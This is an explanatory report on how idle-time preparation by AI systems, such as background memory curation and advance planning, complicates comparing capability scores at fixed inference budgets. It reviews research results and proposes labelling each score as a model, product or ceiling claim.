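# How to report AI capability scores when systems prepare answers during idle time

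## What idle-time preparation is and why it makes scores hard to compare

Idle-time preparation is work that an AI system does on material it already holds, before anyone has asked a question about it. For example, an assistant with a company's contracts on file can read them overnight, write notes, and answer from the notes in the morning. Several widely used products have done background work of this general sort since 2025. This work makes scores hard to compare under a common test method, in which the tester limits how much computation each system may use on a question and then counts the right answers. The limit does not include computation done before the question was asked.

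### Tokens, budgets and scaling curves

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude read and write text in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. A model generates one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so the number of tokens generated is a fair proxy for the computation that went into an answer. The count works well enough for a single model working on documents of similar length, but each token takes more computation when the model is larger or is working with a long document.

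Test-time compute is the computation a system uses after the question arrives. Testers usually measure it in generated tokens, many of which the user may never see. A model can reason at length before answering, or it can attempt the same problem several times and return its most common answer. Either way, accuracy tends to rise with the number of tokens, but with diminishing returns. For example, going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 might improve accuracy as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

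A scaling curve plots one system's accuracy on one test against test-time compute. People usually draw the horizontal axis so that each equal step doubles the compute, which often makes the middle of the curve close to a straight line. The curve eventually flattens because no system can score above 100%, and extra thinking does little for a question that depends on a fact the model never learned.

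A system with a scaling curve has no single accuracy. Two developers could report 50% and 70% for the same model and both be right, because one let it think for much longer. Testers therefore report scores "at a fixed inference budget", where inference means running a trained model, not training it. They give every system the same token limit per question, say 2,000, and compare the accuracies. This limit is the live budget. On the graph, it is a vertical line, and each system's score is the accuracy where its curve crosses that line. A fixed limit is sensible because it stops a developer from winning a comparison by letting the system think ten times as long.

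The rule assumes that the system does nothing between the end of its training and the arrival of the question. Testers seldom had reason to write this assumption down, and it is safe for a competition math problem. The whole problem arrives at once, the system has never seen it before (or should not have), and all the work on it happens after the clock starts, so the token ceiling covers every token the system uses on the problem.

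### The context often arrives before the question

Suppose a property manager gives an assistant a sixty-page lease and asks whether the tenant may end it early. Much of what people ask an assistant is more like this than like a competition problem. The prompt, meaning everything the model receives, has two parts. The lease is the context, which is material the system holds, or could have held, before the question arrives. The question is whether the tenant may end the lease early.

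These two parts can arrive at different times. The manager's office may have uploaded the lease on the day the tenant signed it, months before anyone wondered about leaving. A codebase may be years older than the bug a programmer asks about today. If an assistant keeps a user's past conversations, those are part of the context too, and they are available before the user's next message.

Idle-time compute, which researchers also call sleep-time compute, is computation that a system does in this interval or at any other time when it would otherwise be waiting. It produces a set of prepared notes for later use. For the lease, these might be a list of deadlines, a warning that clause 14 overrides clause 9, or a draft answer to the question tenants ask most often. When the real question comes, the model uses both the notes and the lease to answer it. Researchers have found in experiments that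 this kind of preparation can raise accuracy at a small live budget, though by more for some questions than for others.

A count of tokens generated while answering leaves out this work. The system generated its notes before the count began, and reading them back adds nothing to the count. A tester who limits seconds per question instead of tokens has the same problem, because the time limit doesn't cover the overnight hours.

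A test of a system that can prepare has to specify a starting state, which tests of competition mathematics never had to do. In a cold start, the system has no prepared notes and sees the context and question together for the first time. In a prepared start, it gets the context in advance, with a stated idle budget that limits the idle-time compute it may spend on that context. Neither is the correct test in general, because a cold start switches off part of a product that prepares, while a prepared start lets that product do work that a rival without the feature cannot do.

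### What deployed products do in the background

"Preparation" covers at least three activities, which affect a score differently. A system may reorganise its memory, draft answers to questions it expects, or do work that nobody has requested. The companies' own descriptions cover memory reorganisation and unrequested work much better than they cover answer drafting.

ChatGPT's memory is the clearest example. When it launched in April 2024, it was a list of facts that the model saved only during conversations, mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's chat history and curates memories without waiting for an instruction. At first, dreaming only supplemented the saved list. In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt it into a more capable system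 that needs less computation, and reported better results on its own memory tests.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions an upcoming trip, and the memory records that the user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, dreaming revises the entry to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The system makes this small inference before any question depends on it. When the user later asks for takeaway food that is still open tonight, the model can search near the user's home without first working out that the trip has ended.

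OpenAI also compares answers with and without memory. When asked what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", the model without memory returns a generic checklist, while the model with memory names the user's camera and housing and recommends a compatible part. The comparison illustrates why memory is useful, but it can't show what the background processing contributes, because the model without memory lacks the facts from earlier conversations as well as the notes. To isolate the effect of preparation, a tester would have to give the model the raw conversations along with the question and see how well it answered.

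Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming" for a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents. Agents are systems in which a model works through a multi-step task largely by itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes or shared team preferences, and restructures the memory accordingly. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or approve the changes first. Anthropic launched the feature in May 2026 as a research preview, and developers had to request access.

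According to the announcement, Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work, saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests. Anthropic gives neither the starting rate nor the amount of computation dreaming used, so readers can't tell whether the agents could have improved as much by working longer on each task. Dreaming also complicates testing because it is meant to carry lessons from one session into the next. In a test, each item is a session, so information from one item can stay in the system and help or harm it on a later one, an effect called carry-over in this report.

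Both accounts of dreaming are about memory, and neither describes a system that works out answers in advance. The word "dreaming" is not evidence that a system does this.

ChatGPT began doing work that nobody had requested with Pulse, which OpenAI released in September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system uses the user's memory, chats and feedback each night to decide what might be relevant, researches it, and presents the findings the next day as short cards. Users can say what they would like to see, but they don't have to. OpenAI warned that some cards would not be useful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Any system that prepares for a need it has guessed runs this risk. Its hit rate is the share of questions that its preparation usefully anticipated.

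Dots, the agents OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, go considerably further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say they run on the GPT-6 Astra model, have their own cloud computer, and keep making progress between conversations. Some of this work is ordinary delegation, in which the user sets a goal and the dot pursues it. But the Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says the real value of dots lies in delivering finished work before the user has thought to ask for it.

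When OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December 2026, it gave everyday examples in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. A question-and-answer test would mostly miss the value of this, since the user never asked a question. The same research would still help a great deal if the user asked about the television that evening.

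The remaining kind of preparation, drafting likely answers, could matter most to an accuracy score, because a system with the right draft already in its notes only has to find it. The companies describe similar features, but not this one. OpenAI says that Pulse, with a calendar connected, "might draft a sample meeting agenda", which is a document prepared ahead of need but not an answer to a predicted question. In October 2026 the company added a feature to Codex, its coding product, that predicts the user's next message and offers it in the message box. The release notes don't describe any work on the reply before the user sends the message.

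A tester should therefore not assume that ChatGPT or Claude stores drafted answers. Product announcements don't rule it out either, because companies leave much of their engineering out of them. The only safe course is to ask the developer or to design the test so that it would reveal drafted answers.

The computation involved is not negligible, however it is divided between these activities. OpenAI cut the computation needed to serve dreaming to its free users about fivefold before it offered them the rebuilt version. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said dots were originally restricted to the most expensive plans partly because they are compute-intensive. The company credited efficiency gains for the later expansion. None of this yields a figure in tokens per user or per document.

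Customers cannot easily get a measure of this computation from a usage meter either. For the first month, OpenAI did not count work by dots against eligible users' plan allowances, and it does not count the Codex predictions while they remain in beta. According to Ortiz, a new activity view in the ChatGPT app lets users watch, stop or redirect what their dots are doing. This helps with supervision, but a list of tasks does not show how much computation they used.

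### Two products and one model

An invented example with made-up figures shows the difficulty. Products A and B both answer questions about long contracts and run the same underlying model.

Product A works only when someone asks it a question. With a live budget of 2,000 tokens per question, it answers 60% of the test questions correctly. Each doubling of the live budget adds 6.5 percentage points over the range of interest, so at 10,000 tokens it would reach about 75%.

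When a customer uploads a contract, Product B prepares for questions by spending 20,000 idle tokens studying it and keeping notes. It then uses the notes to answer each question, and scores 75% with a live budget of 2,000 tokens per question.

A buyer who looks up the two products in a published comparison might find this:

| Product | Accuracy at 2,000 tokens per question |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
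| B | 75% |

Every entry is accurate. Both products answered the same questions under the same limit, and B scored 15 points higher. That difference matters to a customer who uploads contracts well in advance and wants quick answers. But both products use the same model, and the table omits the 20,000 tokens that B used on each contract. A reader who knows only the usual meaning of a fixed budget will therefore wrongly conclude that B has the better model, or at least conclude without support that B gets more out of the same amount of computation. How much the omitted tokens matter depends on how many questions the customer asks about each contract, since B can spread the tokens over all of them, which is known as amortisation.

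If the model is the same and the live budget is the same, what exactly is B 15 points better at?

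## What experiments show about preparing before the question arrives

Product B's 15-point lead was a made-up example, but researchers have measured this kind of lead by giving one model the same questions with and without a chance to prepare. Preparation usually helped when the system could use only a little computation after the question arrived. It often made no difference when the system could use a lot, and in several experiments it made the answers worse.

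### Splitting math problems into context and question

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, described preparation in a short notation. Call the question q, the context c and the answer a. Without preparation, the model receives q and c together and works within a live budget B:

T_B(q, c) → a

With preparation, the model first works on the context alone and turns it into prepared notes, c′. When the question arrives, it answers from the notes within a much smaller live budget b:

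S(c) → c′

T_b(q, c′) → a

T and S stand for whatever reasoning methods the system uses. S does not take q as input, so the model has to predict what will be useful. In these experiments c′ replaced c, so any detail the model left out of its notes was unavailable when the question arrived.

One of the test problems shows how much a model can do in advance. The context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question asks for how many values of n up to 2024 Bob can force a win. A model can work out from the rules alone that Bob wins exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. With that fact in its notes, it only has to count such numbers up to 2024, and there are 809.

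Lin and colleagues made their tests by splitting existing problems in two, using the last sentence as the question and everything before it as the context. They used 7,500 grade-school word problems from GSM-Symbolic, at two levels of difficulty, and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American high-school competition. A few AIME problems are only one sentence long, so the context was empty and the model had nothing to prepare.

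The researchers had the model produce the notes by drawing inferences from the context, and let it rewrite the result up to ten times. For AIME, they also told it to guess how the problem might continue and to compute anything that could help. They ran the word problems on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and AIME on o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing each model with itself, with and without notes. Even this comparison needs some care, because the team deliberately chose models that did badly with little test-time compute and improved with more. A current model that solves a word problem correctly in a few dozen tokens has almost nothing to gain from notes.

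The team then varied the live budget. For the GPT-4o models, they wrote five prompts, ranging from one that asked for a single-sentence answer to one that told the model to check every step. For the reasoning models, they mostly used the developers' effort settings. This gave two scaling curves per model, one with preparation and one without.

At small live budgets, the prepared models were much more accurate than the unprepared ones. They reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the live tokens, on both the word problems and AIME. Lin and colleagues then increased the idle budget. They had the GPT-4o models write several sets of notes in parallel and answer with all of them in view, and they raised the reasoning effort of o1 and o3-mini during preparation. At a similar live budget, this improved accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and up to 18% on AIME. On the word problems,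 the gains were larger for the stronger model and on the harder version.

The fivefold saving leaves out the tokens the models used to prepare the notes. Under the team's cost model, which includes those tokens, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context.

The same omission affects a second comparison in the study. A system can also use extra computation without keeping the user waiting by producing k answers in parallel. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right, which is generous because a real system would need a way to recognise the right one. Preparation generally beat pass@k at the same number of live tokens. This is good evidence that notes help a waiting user more than several quick attempts do, but weaker evidence about efficiency, because the prepared models also used idle tokens that weren't counted.

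The team tested whether the context of each split problem gave away its question, which would have let the models solve the whole problem early. They showed the models only the context and had them guess the most likely question and answer it. This context-only baseline scored far below the prepared models, so guessing the single most likely question cannot account for the gains.

### Where the gains ran out

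On AIME, o1 gained little from preparation, although the other three reasoning models improved clearly.

On the word problems, the advantage also disappeared as the live budget grew, and at the largest budgets the models without notes scored slightly higher. Lin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the model, but they did not test this explanation. Because the two scaling curves cross, a tester who reports accuracy at a single live budget could find that preparation helps or that it hurts, depending on the budget chosen.

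Five parallel sets of notes generally gave higher accuracy than ten, so more preparation did not always help. The extra notes may have distracted the answering model, which had to read all ten sets.

Preparation had its weakest result on the most realistic task, which used 33 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from two open-source projects. Each pull request added a feature and changed at least three files. During preparation, an agent read related pull requests, explored the code and summarised what it had learned. It then had a limited number of steps to work on the actual task. The agent without preparation received the same related pull requests together with the task.

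Here preparation saved at most about a third of the live tokens (a factor of 1.5, against 5 for the math problems), and only at low budgets. At high budgets the unprepared agent did better because it found about as many of the right files and edited fewer wrong ones. Perhaps the prepared agent had looked at more of the codebase and so was more likely to change it. The projects had no ready-made tests for these features, so the researchers compared the files the agent changed with those the human programmers had changed, which means an agent could score perfectly even if its code didn't run.

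### Predictable questions gained more

People could ask far more questions about a document than they ever will, and notes prepared in advance help only if they are relevant to the question someone does ask. Lin and colleagues therefore expected preparation to help most when the question is easy to predict from the context.

The researchers measured this with another language model, Llama2-70B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could use it to calculate how likely each question was given the context before it. They used the logarithm of that probability as the question's predictability score and sorted the word problems into five groups from least to most predictable. Then they compared accuracy with and without notes at the smallest live budget. In both versions of the test, the accuracy advantage from preparation grew as the questions became more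 predictable.

Two of the published examples make the result plausible. In the most predictable problem of the easier version, a man has 10 square yards of grapes, with 87 grapes on every two-thirds of a square yard, and harvests once a year. The question is how many grapes he can harvest in two years. Useful notes would already include the yield of one harvest, 1,305 grapes, so the model would only have to double it. In the least predictable problem, two people have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store, and the question is how much time they have left after spending 48 minutes getting coffee. The coffee appears only in the question, so the model could not have accounted for it in its notes.

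The predictable questions in the examples were also much simpler, as the team acknowledges. Simplicity alone could make notes more useful, because a smaller step remains between the notes and the answer. The study didn't vary predictability while holding difficulty fixed, so the analysis can't separate the two effects. Under either explanation, the choice of questions changes how much a product appears to gain from preparing.

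### Planning while a tool runs

An agent has idle time even in the middle of a task, while it waits for a tool such as a web search or a program to return a result. By then it has received the question but not the result.

In *IdleSpec* (2026), the model uses these waits to write two types of short plan while the tool runs. A progressive draft assumes that the result will be useful and proposes the next step. A recovery draft assumes that the current step will fail and proposes a different route to the same goal. The model keeps drafting until the result arrives, and at most five plans are kept. It then reads the result and the plans, with an instruction that it may use, combine or ignore the plans.

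The system chooses which type to draft at random, with odds that depend on the model's earlier forecasts. After each tool result, the model forecasts whether progress or recovery will matter more during the next wait. The system keeps two counts, α for forecasts of progress and β for forecasts of recovery, both starting at 1. Before each draft, it draws a number between 0 and 1 from the Beta(α, β) distribution. The number tends to be closer to 1 when α is larger and closer to 0 when β is larger. If it is above 0.5, the system writes a progressive draft; otherwise, it writes a recovery draft. A run of progress forecasts therefore makes progressive drafts more likely without ruling out recovery drafts.

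The researchers compared three versions of each agent. One did nothing while waiting, one used the waits for sleep-time compute, following Lin and colleagues, and one used IdleSpec. They tested the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools such as web search and file readers, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require several linked searches.

| Model | No idle work | Sleep-time compute | IdleSpec |
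|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Each figure is an unweighted average of four accuracies, one for each of GAIA's three difficulty levels and one for FRAMES. The 26 hardest GAIA questions therefore count as much as the 86 of medium difficulty, and results also varied most between runs at the hardest level. Still, IdleSpec had the best average with all three models.

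The middle column shows that a method that works on a fixed text can be useless or harmful when the missing information is a tool result. This is not a failed replication of the math experiments, because the researchers changed a few words of the published prompt for sleep-time compute to suit agents and applied it to waits it was not designed for.

The most informative numbers for reporting scores come from a smaller comparison, which ran Qwen3.5-4B on the medium GAIA questions. *IdleSpec* lists the output tokens each method used during idle time and at other times. One of the methods is an agent that made a new plan after each tool result, while the user waited.

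| Method | Accuracy | Idle tokens | Live tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 26.4% | 0 | 7,126 |
| Planning after each result | 32.2% | 0 | 12,234 |
| Sleep-time compute | 21.3% | 3,393 | 7,048 |
| IdleSpec | 31.8% | 5,284 | 5,966 |

IdleSpec and ordinary planning reached almost the same accuracy. IdleSpec used about half as many live tokens as ordinary planning, but its total of 11,250 tokens was only 8% lower. Nearly all of its advantage came from doing the planning while nobody was waiting. That is a real improvement for users, but reporting only live tokens would be misleading, as it was for Products A and B.

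The waiting time stayed about the same. In a separate timed run with Gemini-2.5-Flash, tasks at the three GAIA levels took 99, 196 and 376 seconds with IdleSpec, compared with 107, 191 and 374 without it. The researchers acknowledge that the extra tokens raise the cost of each task for anyone who pays by the token.

They also tried the method on MLE-Bench Lite, in which an agent enters 22 past machine-learning competitions and has 24 hours for each. Running code took more than 12 times as long as reasoning, so the agent had plenty of time to plan while it waited. The number of competitions in which it won a medal rose from 8 (36.4%) to 10 (45.5%). This was a difference of two competitions in a single run, so chance could easily explain it.

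*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on newer models and harder tasks. While the main process waits for a tool result, four side processes check the current plan's assumptions, recall earlier constraints, rehearse likely next steps and suggest alternatives. Each writes notes of at most 25 words, so that little is lost when the tool result interrupts it. The share of tasks solved did not change significantly in seven of the nine pairings of a model with a benchmark. In the other two, both on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose by 12.4 and 10.2 points. The main process generated up to 43% fewer tokens in six of the nine pairings.

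This study controlled for the extra computation in four pairings, where the team could force the model to reason on live time for at least as many tokens as the side processes had used. Second Thought solved between 2 and 6 percentage points more tasks than this control, with fewer live tokens. These margins are small for tests of 89 and 150 tasks, but Second Thought did better in all four pairings. The results suggest that what a model thinks about during the wait matters as well as how much it thinks.

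Another variant let the side processes finish while the main process waited for them. On coding tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unmodified agent solved 48.7%, the normal version of Second Thought 52.0% and this slower version 56.7%. The slower version could use up to 48,400 live tokens per task, compared with 20,300 for the normal version, so cutting the side processes short reduced the user's wait but also lowered accuracy. Even the normal version raised the cost of each coding task by 66% to 182%, mostly because every side process had to reread the task's history.

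### Guessing what the user will need next

The pauses between a user's messages give a system more time to prepare than most tool calls do. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 real sessions with coding agents and found that in the median session, models and tools ran only 20% of the time. Most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAct, an assistant that works during idle time. After each reply, it predicts what the user will need next, scores each prediction on criteria including relevance and timeliness, and searches for information on those that score well. It then sends the user the result unprompted, saves it for a later reply, or stores it silently.

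The team tested ProAct on its own benchmark, ProActEval, which has 200 invented scenarios in 40 fields. Each scenario comes with a sheet of facts and an ordered list of things the user will want to know. The list marks which needs can be predicted from earlier ones. In one scenario, a new employee asks whether the company matches retirement contributions, so the next questions will probably be about how to enroll and when the money becomes theirs. The assistant never sees the list. One language model plays the user, and another judges which needs each reply has met. The simulated user doesn't ask for anything the assistant has already supplied.

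ProAct met all the essential needs in an average of 6.9 turns, against 8.1 for the same assistant without background work, a reduction of 14.8%. Unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5% of all claims, which the team reports as a 28.1% reduction in hallucinations. These are fair measures of a helpful conversation, but they don't measure accuracy at a fixed live budget. The designers also built the scenarios to contain predictable needs and rejected those with too few. The results therefore show what anticipation can achieve when needs are predictable, but not how often real users are this predictable.

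Hu and colleagues report ProAct's background computation, which few others have done for a conversational assistant. ProAct used 111,800 extra tokens per scenario, or about 93,000 for each turn it saved. The average run took 687 seconds instead of 265.

A version without the prediction step still searched in the background, but it didn't use forecasts to choose topics. It used 69,800 tokens per scenario and saved less than a tenth of a turn. The size of an idle budget alone is therefore a poor guide to its benefit, which depends on what the system uses it for.

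Other details in the study suggest that some of ProAct's advantage did not come from idle time. The team also tested a model that was given a simple instruction to offer help proactively and the whole fact sheet at every turn. It needed 7.1 turns on average, achieving about four-fifths of ProAct's saving, although by the judge's count it anticipated only 2% of the predictable needs. In the one conversation the paper traces from start to finish, part of the saving came from the assistant's first reply, which it wrote before the prediction step had run.

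### How prepared notes mislead

In some cases from the agent experiments, the notes led the agent to answer a solvable question incorrectly. *IdleSpec* describes a question about which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. Chelsea won in 2021, when France held the World Cup after winning it in 2018. While waiting for a search, the model using sleep-time compute confused the World Cup holder with the club's home country and wrote in its notes that the answer was England because Chelsea is in England. The agent never looked up the World Cup and answered "England".

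A second question asked for the difference between the boxers Mike Tyson's and Tyson Fury's ages at their first defeats. An earlier search had returned Mike Tyson's correct date of birth, but the notes gave a different one, along with a defeat for Fury that never happened. The agent copied the resulting wrong answer from the notes. These cases show that the answering model can treat a guess in its notes as an established fact, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem.

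*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes notes that record what a document says, such as an index of events, from notes that depend on a guess about the question. The first kind remains valid whatever the question is, while the second is valid only if the guess is right, so the system has to spend time checking it after the question arrives. In a worked example with assumed timings and a deadline of 4.5 seconds, a system with a general index answers any question at 4.25 seconds. A system that prepares for a guessed question answers at 4.5 seconds if the guess is right and at 5.5 seconds if it is wrong, because it has to start again. The index takes nearly twice as much work as a correct guess, which is why a system might guess anyway.

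Accuracy also depends on whether the model must follow the plans it drafted. *IdleSpec* reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3% on FRAMES when forced to follow all its plans, the same as with no plans, and 65.3% when following them was optional.

Notes can also get worse as a system revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn past work into written lessons and keep revising them. Because these lessons cover many tasks rather than one document, they are closer to the "dreaming" features of ChatGPT and Claude than to the math experiments. In the team's clearest test, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles it could solve every time and revised its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available throughout. After repeated passes through the set, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles.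 When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all.

More capable agents with full control over their own memory followed a similar course over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

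All four improved at first and then declined, and two finished below their scores without memory. The decline came largely from the rewriting. In a related test with GPT-5.4, accuracy was 43.2% when the model kept editing its lessons, 70.0% when it could only add new ones without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when it kept the original records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system should preserve the records and rewrite them sparingly. The score of a product with a memory may therefore depend on how long the product has been running.

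### Conditions for a gain, no effect or a loss

The clearest gains came with small live budgets and with questions that drew heavily on material the system already held. Question answering over a stable collection of documents fits that description, and *Panini* (2026) adds newer supporting evidence. It turns documents into linked pairs of questions and answers before any user asks a question. It had the best average score across six question-answering benchmarks, and its answering model read 2 to 30 times fewer tokens of context than competing systems. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) prepares without written notes by moving the extra processing inside the network.

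Preparation did not improve accuracy when tool calls left too little time for it. *IdleSpec* grouped GAIA questions by the share of the agent's tool calls that finished before the model could complete a single reasoning step. Accuracy was 50% with and without the method on questions where more than three-quarters of the calls were that short, but the method raised it from 39% to 46% where fewer than a quarter were.

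A correct prediction could also fail to help. ProAct anticipated at least one need in 192 of its 200 scenarios, but in 82 of those the user still had to ask as many questions as before. Sometimes the information came too late, and sometimes the user would have received it in the same reply anyway. A high hit rate therefore doesn't prove a benefit unless the tester counts only the predictions that made a difference.

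The losses had several causes: notes that distracted a model when it had time to think, guesses that it treated as facts, and lessons that were degraded by revision. Hu and colleagues found another cause, which was that volunteered information displaced the answer the user wanted. In 6 of the 200 scenarios, ProAct met fewer of the user's essential needs than the assistant that did no background work. In one of these scenarios, the user was deciding which museum objects to conserve first and had 14 needs. The assistant that did no background work met all 14, while ProAct correctly anticipated 30% of the predictable ones and met only 7 of the 14.

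## Decide whether the score describes the model, the product or the most that can be reached

Product B is better than Product A at answering questions about contracts it has had time to study. Whether that counts as a 15-point lead depends on what the score is supposed to show. A tester should decide that first, because most later choices follow from it.

A score can support three kinds of claim. A model claim is about how well a model performs with a stated amount of computation. A product claim is about how well a product serves a user who waits a stated time and pays a stated price. A ceiling claim is about the most a system can do when its owner spends freely.

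It is established practice to start from the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark. There is no settled standard for which starting state to use for each purpose, so the pairings below are a proposal.

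| Claim | Starting state | Likely mistake if the tester chooses otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cold start | Readers credit the model with what its prepared notes contributed |
| Product | Prepared start, plus a cold start if users often ask straight away | Buyers expect worse answers than they would get |
| Ceiling | Both, with rising budgets | Readers take one test's result for the system's limit |

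### Choosing the starting state

A cold start suits a claim about the model because all the work on a question happens within the live budget. Products A and B run the same model, so if B uses it in the same way as A, both should score about 60% from a cold start. That is the right result for someone choosing between models. From a prepared start, B would score 75%, which would suggest a difference between models that doesn't exist.

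The exception is a test of which of two models is better at preparing. This depends partly on the model's own ability, since in the word-problem experiments the stronger model gained more from its notes. Such a test needs a prepared start, with the same idle budget and instructions for both models. Testers should report the result as a model claim, but a narrower one.

To support a claim about a product, the tester should use a prepared start that resembles real use. If customers typically upload a contract on Monday and ask about it on Thursday, the product should have the contract for about three days before the test questions arrive. With only a cold-start score, these customers would expect 60% when they would get 75%. But a customer who asks about a contract immediately after uploading it will get something close to the cold-start score, so the tester should report both scores if the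 product has both kinds of customer. The tester should also report the wait in seconds and the price in money, because users experience these more directly than token counts.

A user may not be able to tell from accuracy alone whether the product is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) warned that people can't necessarily delegate tasks as long as a model's time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Working out how much a model speeds up research also requires measuring the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Preparation can shorten the wait, but people still have to check the output, and a wrong guess in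 the notes may make that take longer.

To claim that a score is the most a system can reach, the tester should try both cold and prepared starts and raise both budgets. Notes may improve the score, but in the math experiments the models without notes were slightly ahead at the largest live budgets. The tester should report the highest score from any combination, together with the budgets that produced it.

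Even that score is only a lower bound, since a better method might raise it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its own results as lower bounds, although the models had 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits.

A ceiling score makes a poor product claim because it can depend on help that users can't give. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the test they told the model after each submission whether the answer was right. A property manager asking about a lease can't do that, because the manager doesn't know the answer.

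### Whether idle compute should count

People disagree about whether a report must count idle-time compute. Some people think it need not, because users care about the answer, the wait and the price, and have no reason to care what the provider's servers did overnight. Much other software also does work in advance. A search engine indexes the web before anyone types a query, and nobody adds the indexing to the time a search takes. Similarly, testers don't add the compute used to train a model to the tokens it uses on a question.

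On the other view, uncounted compute can be mistaken for ability, because systems can use idle time to get around the fixed budget. The amounts could matter, because inference compute can partly replace training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, roughly estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute for the same performance. The estimate concerns inference in general, not idle time. But if some of the extra inference happens before the question and nobody counts it, a weaker model can look as good as a stronger one.

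The best argument for ignoring idle compute is that it resembles training, but the resemblance is only partial. A model is trained before it processes any particular customer's documents, and what it learns helps with all of them. Idle compute recurs with each new context, and notes on one contract seldom help with another. Product B uses 20,000 idle tokens per contract, so a customer who uploads 1,000 contracts a month adds 20 million idle tokens a month. Two models with equal live scores could differ greatly in this recurring use of compute.

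Longer tasks take more tokens, so those who want idle compute counted go too far if they treat any large token count as a sign that extra compute raised the score. A system that uses many idle tokens on a 300-page contract may only be reading it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the compute a larger task needs from extra compute used to improve the result on the same task, often with little gain for the amount used. Extra compute may also bring no benefit, as ProAct's searches without predictions showed. Some of what a good preparing system achieves therefore comes from skill in choosing what to prepare.

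The case for counting idle computation is stronger when the claim is about the model. Such a claim describes performance with a stated amount of computation, so it is false if that amount leaves some out. Testers therefore have to either use a cold start or report the idle tokens used in a prepared start.

For a product claim, the users' view is mostly right. A customer who knows the accuracy, the wait and the full price can choose sensibly without knowing when the provider did the work. But the listed price may not be the full price. For example, a comparison made while dots were exempt from usage allowances would have missed a cost that users could face later. A company that runs a model on its own hardware also pays for every idle token. In such cases, the tester has to count idle compute to get the price right.

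To support a claim about the most a system can reach, the test should leave idle compute unrestricted, and the report should state how much the system used. If the tester excluded preparation, the score would miss part of what the system can do. If the report left out the amount of idle compute, readers couldn't judge who has the resources to get the same result.

Much of the dispute therefore arises because people have different claims in mind. It persists in public rankings, where model developers and customers read the same column of numbers. The simplest remedy is to label each score with the claim it supports. Product B's entry could read "product claim: 75%, after overnight preparation", with the wait and the price listed beside it.

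### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing language models is new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The announcement does not mention preparation before the task.

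The International Network's document builds on the NIST draft and adds more detail about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. NIST calls this performance optimisation. It can involve rewording instructions, changing how the model receives the task, or letting it reason for longer. The International Network warns that without it, evaluators risk badly misjudging what a model can do. They should choose a reasoning effort that suits the purpose of the test and report it.

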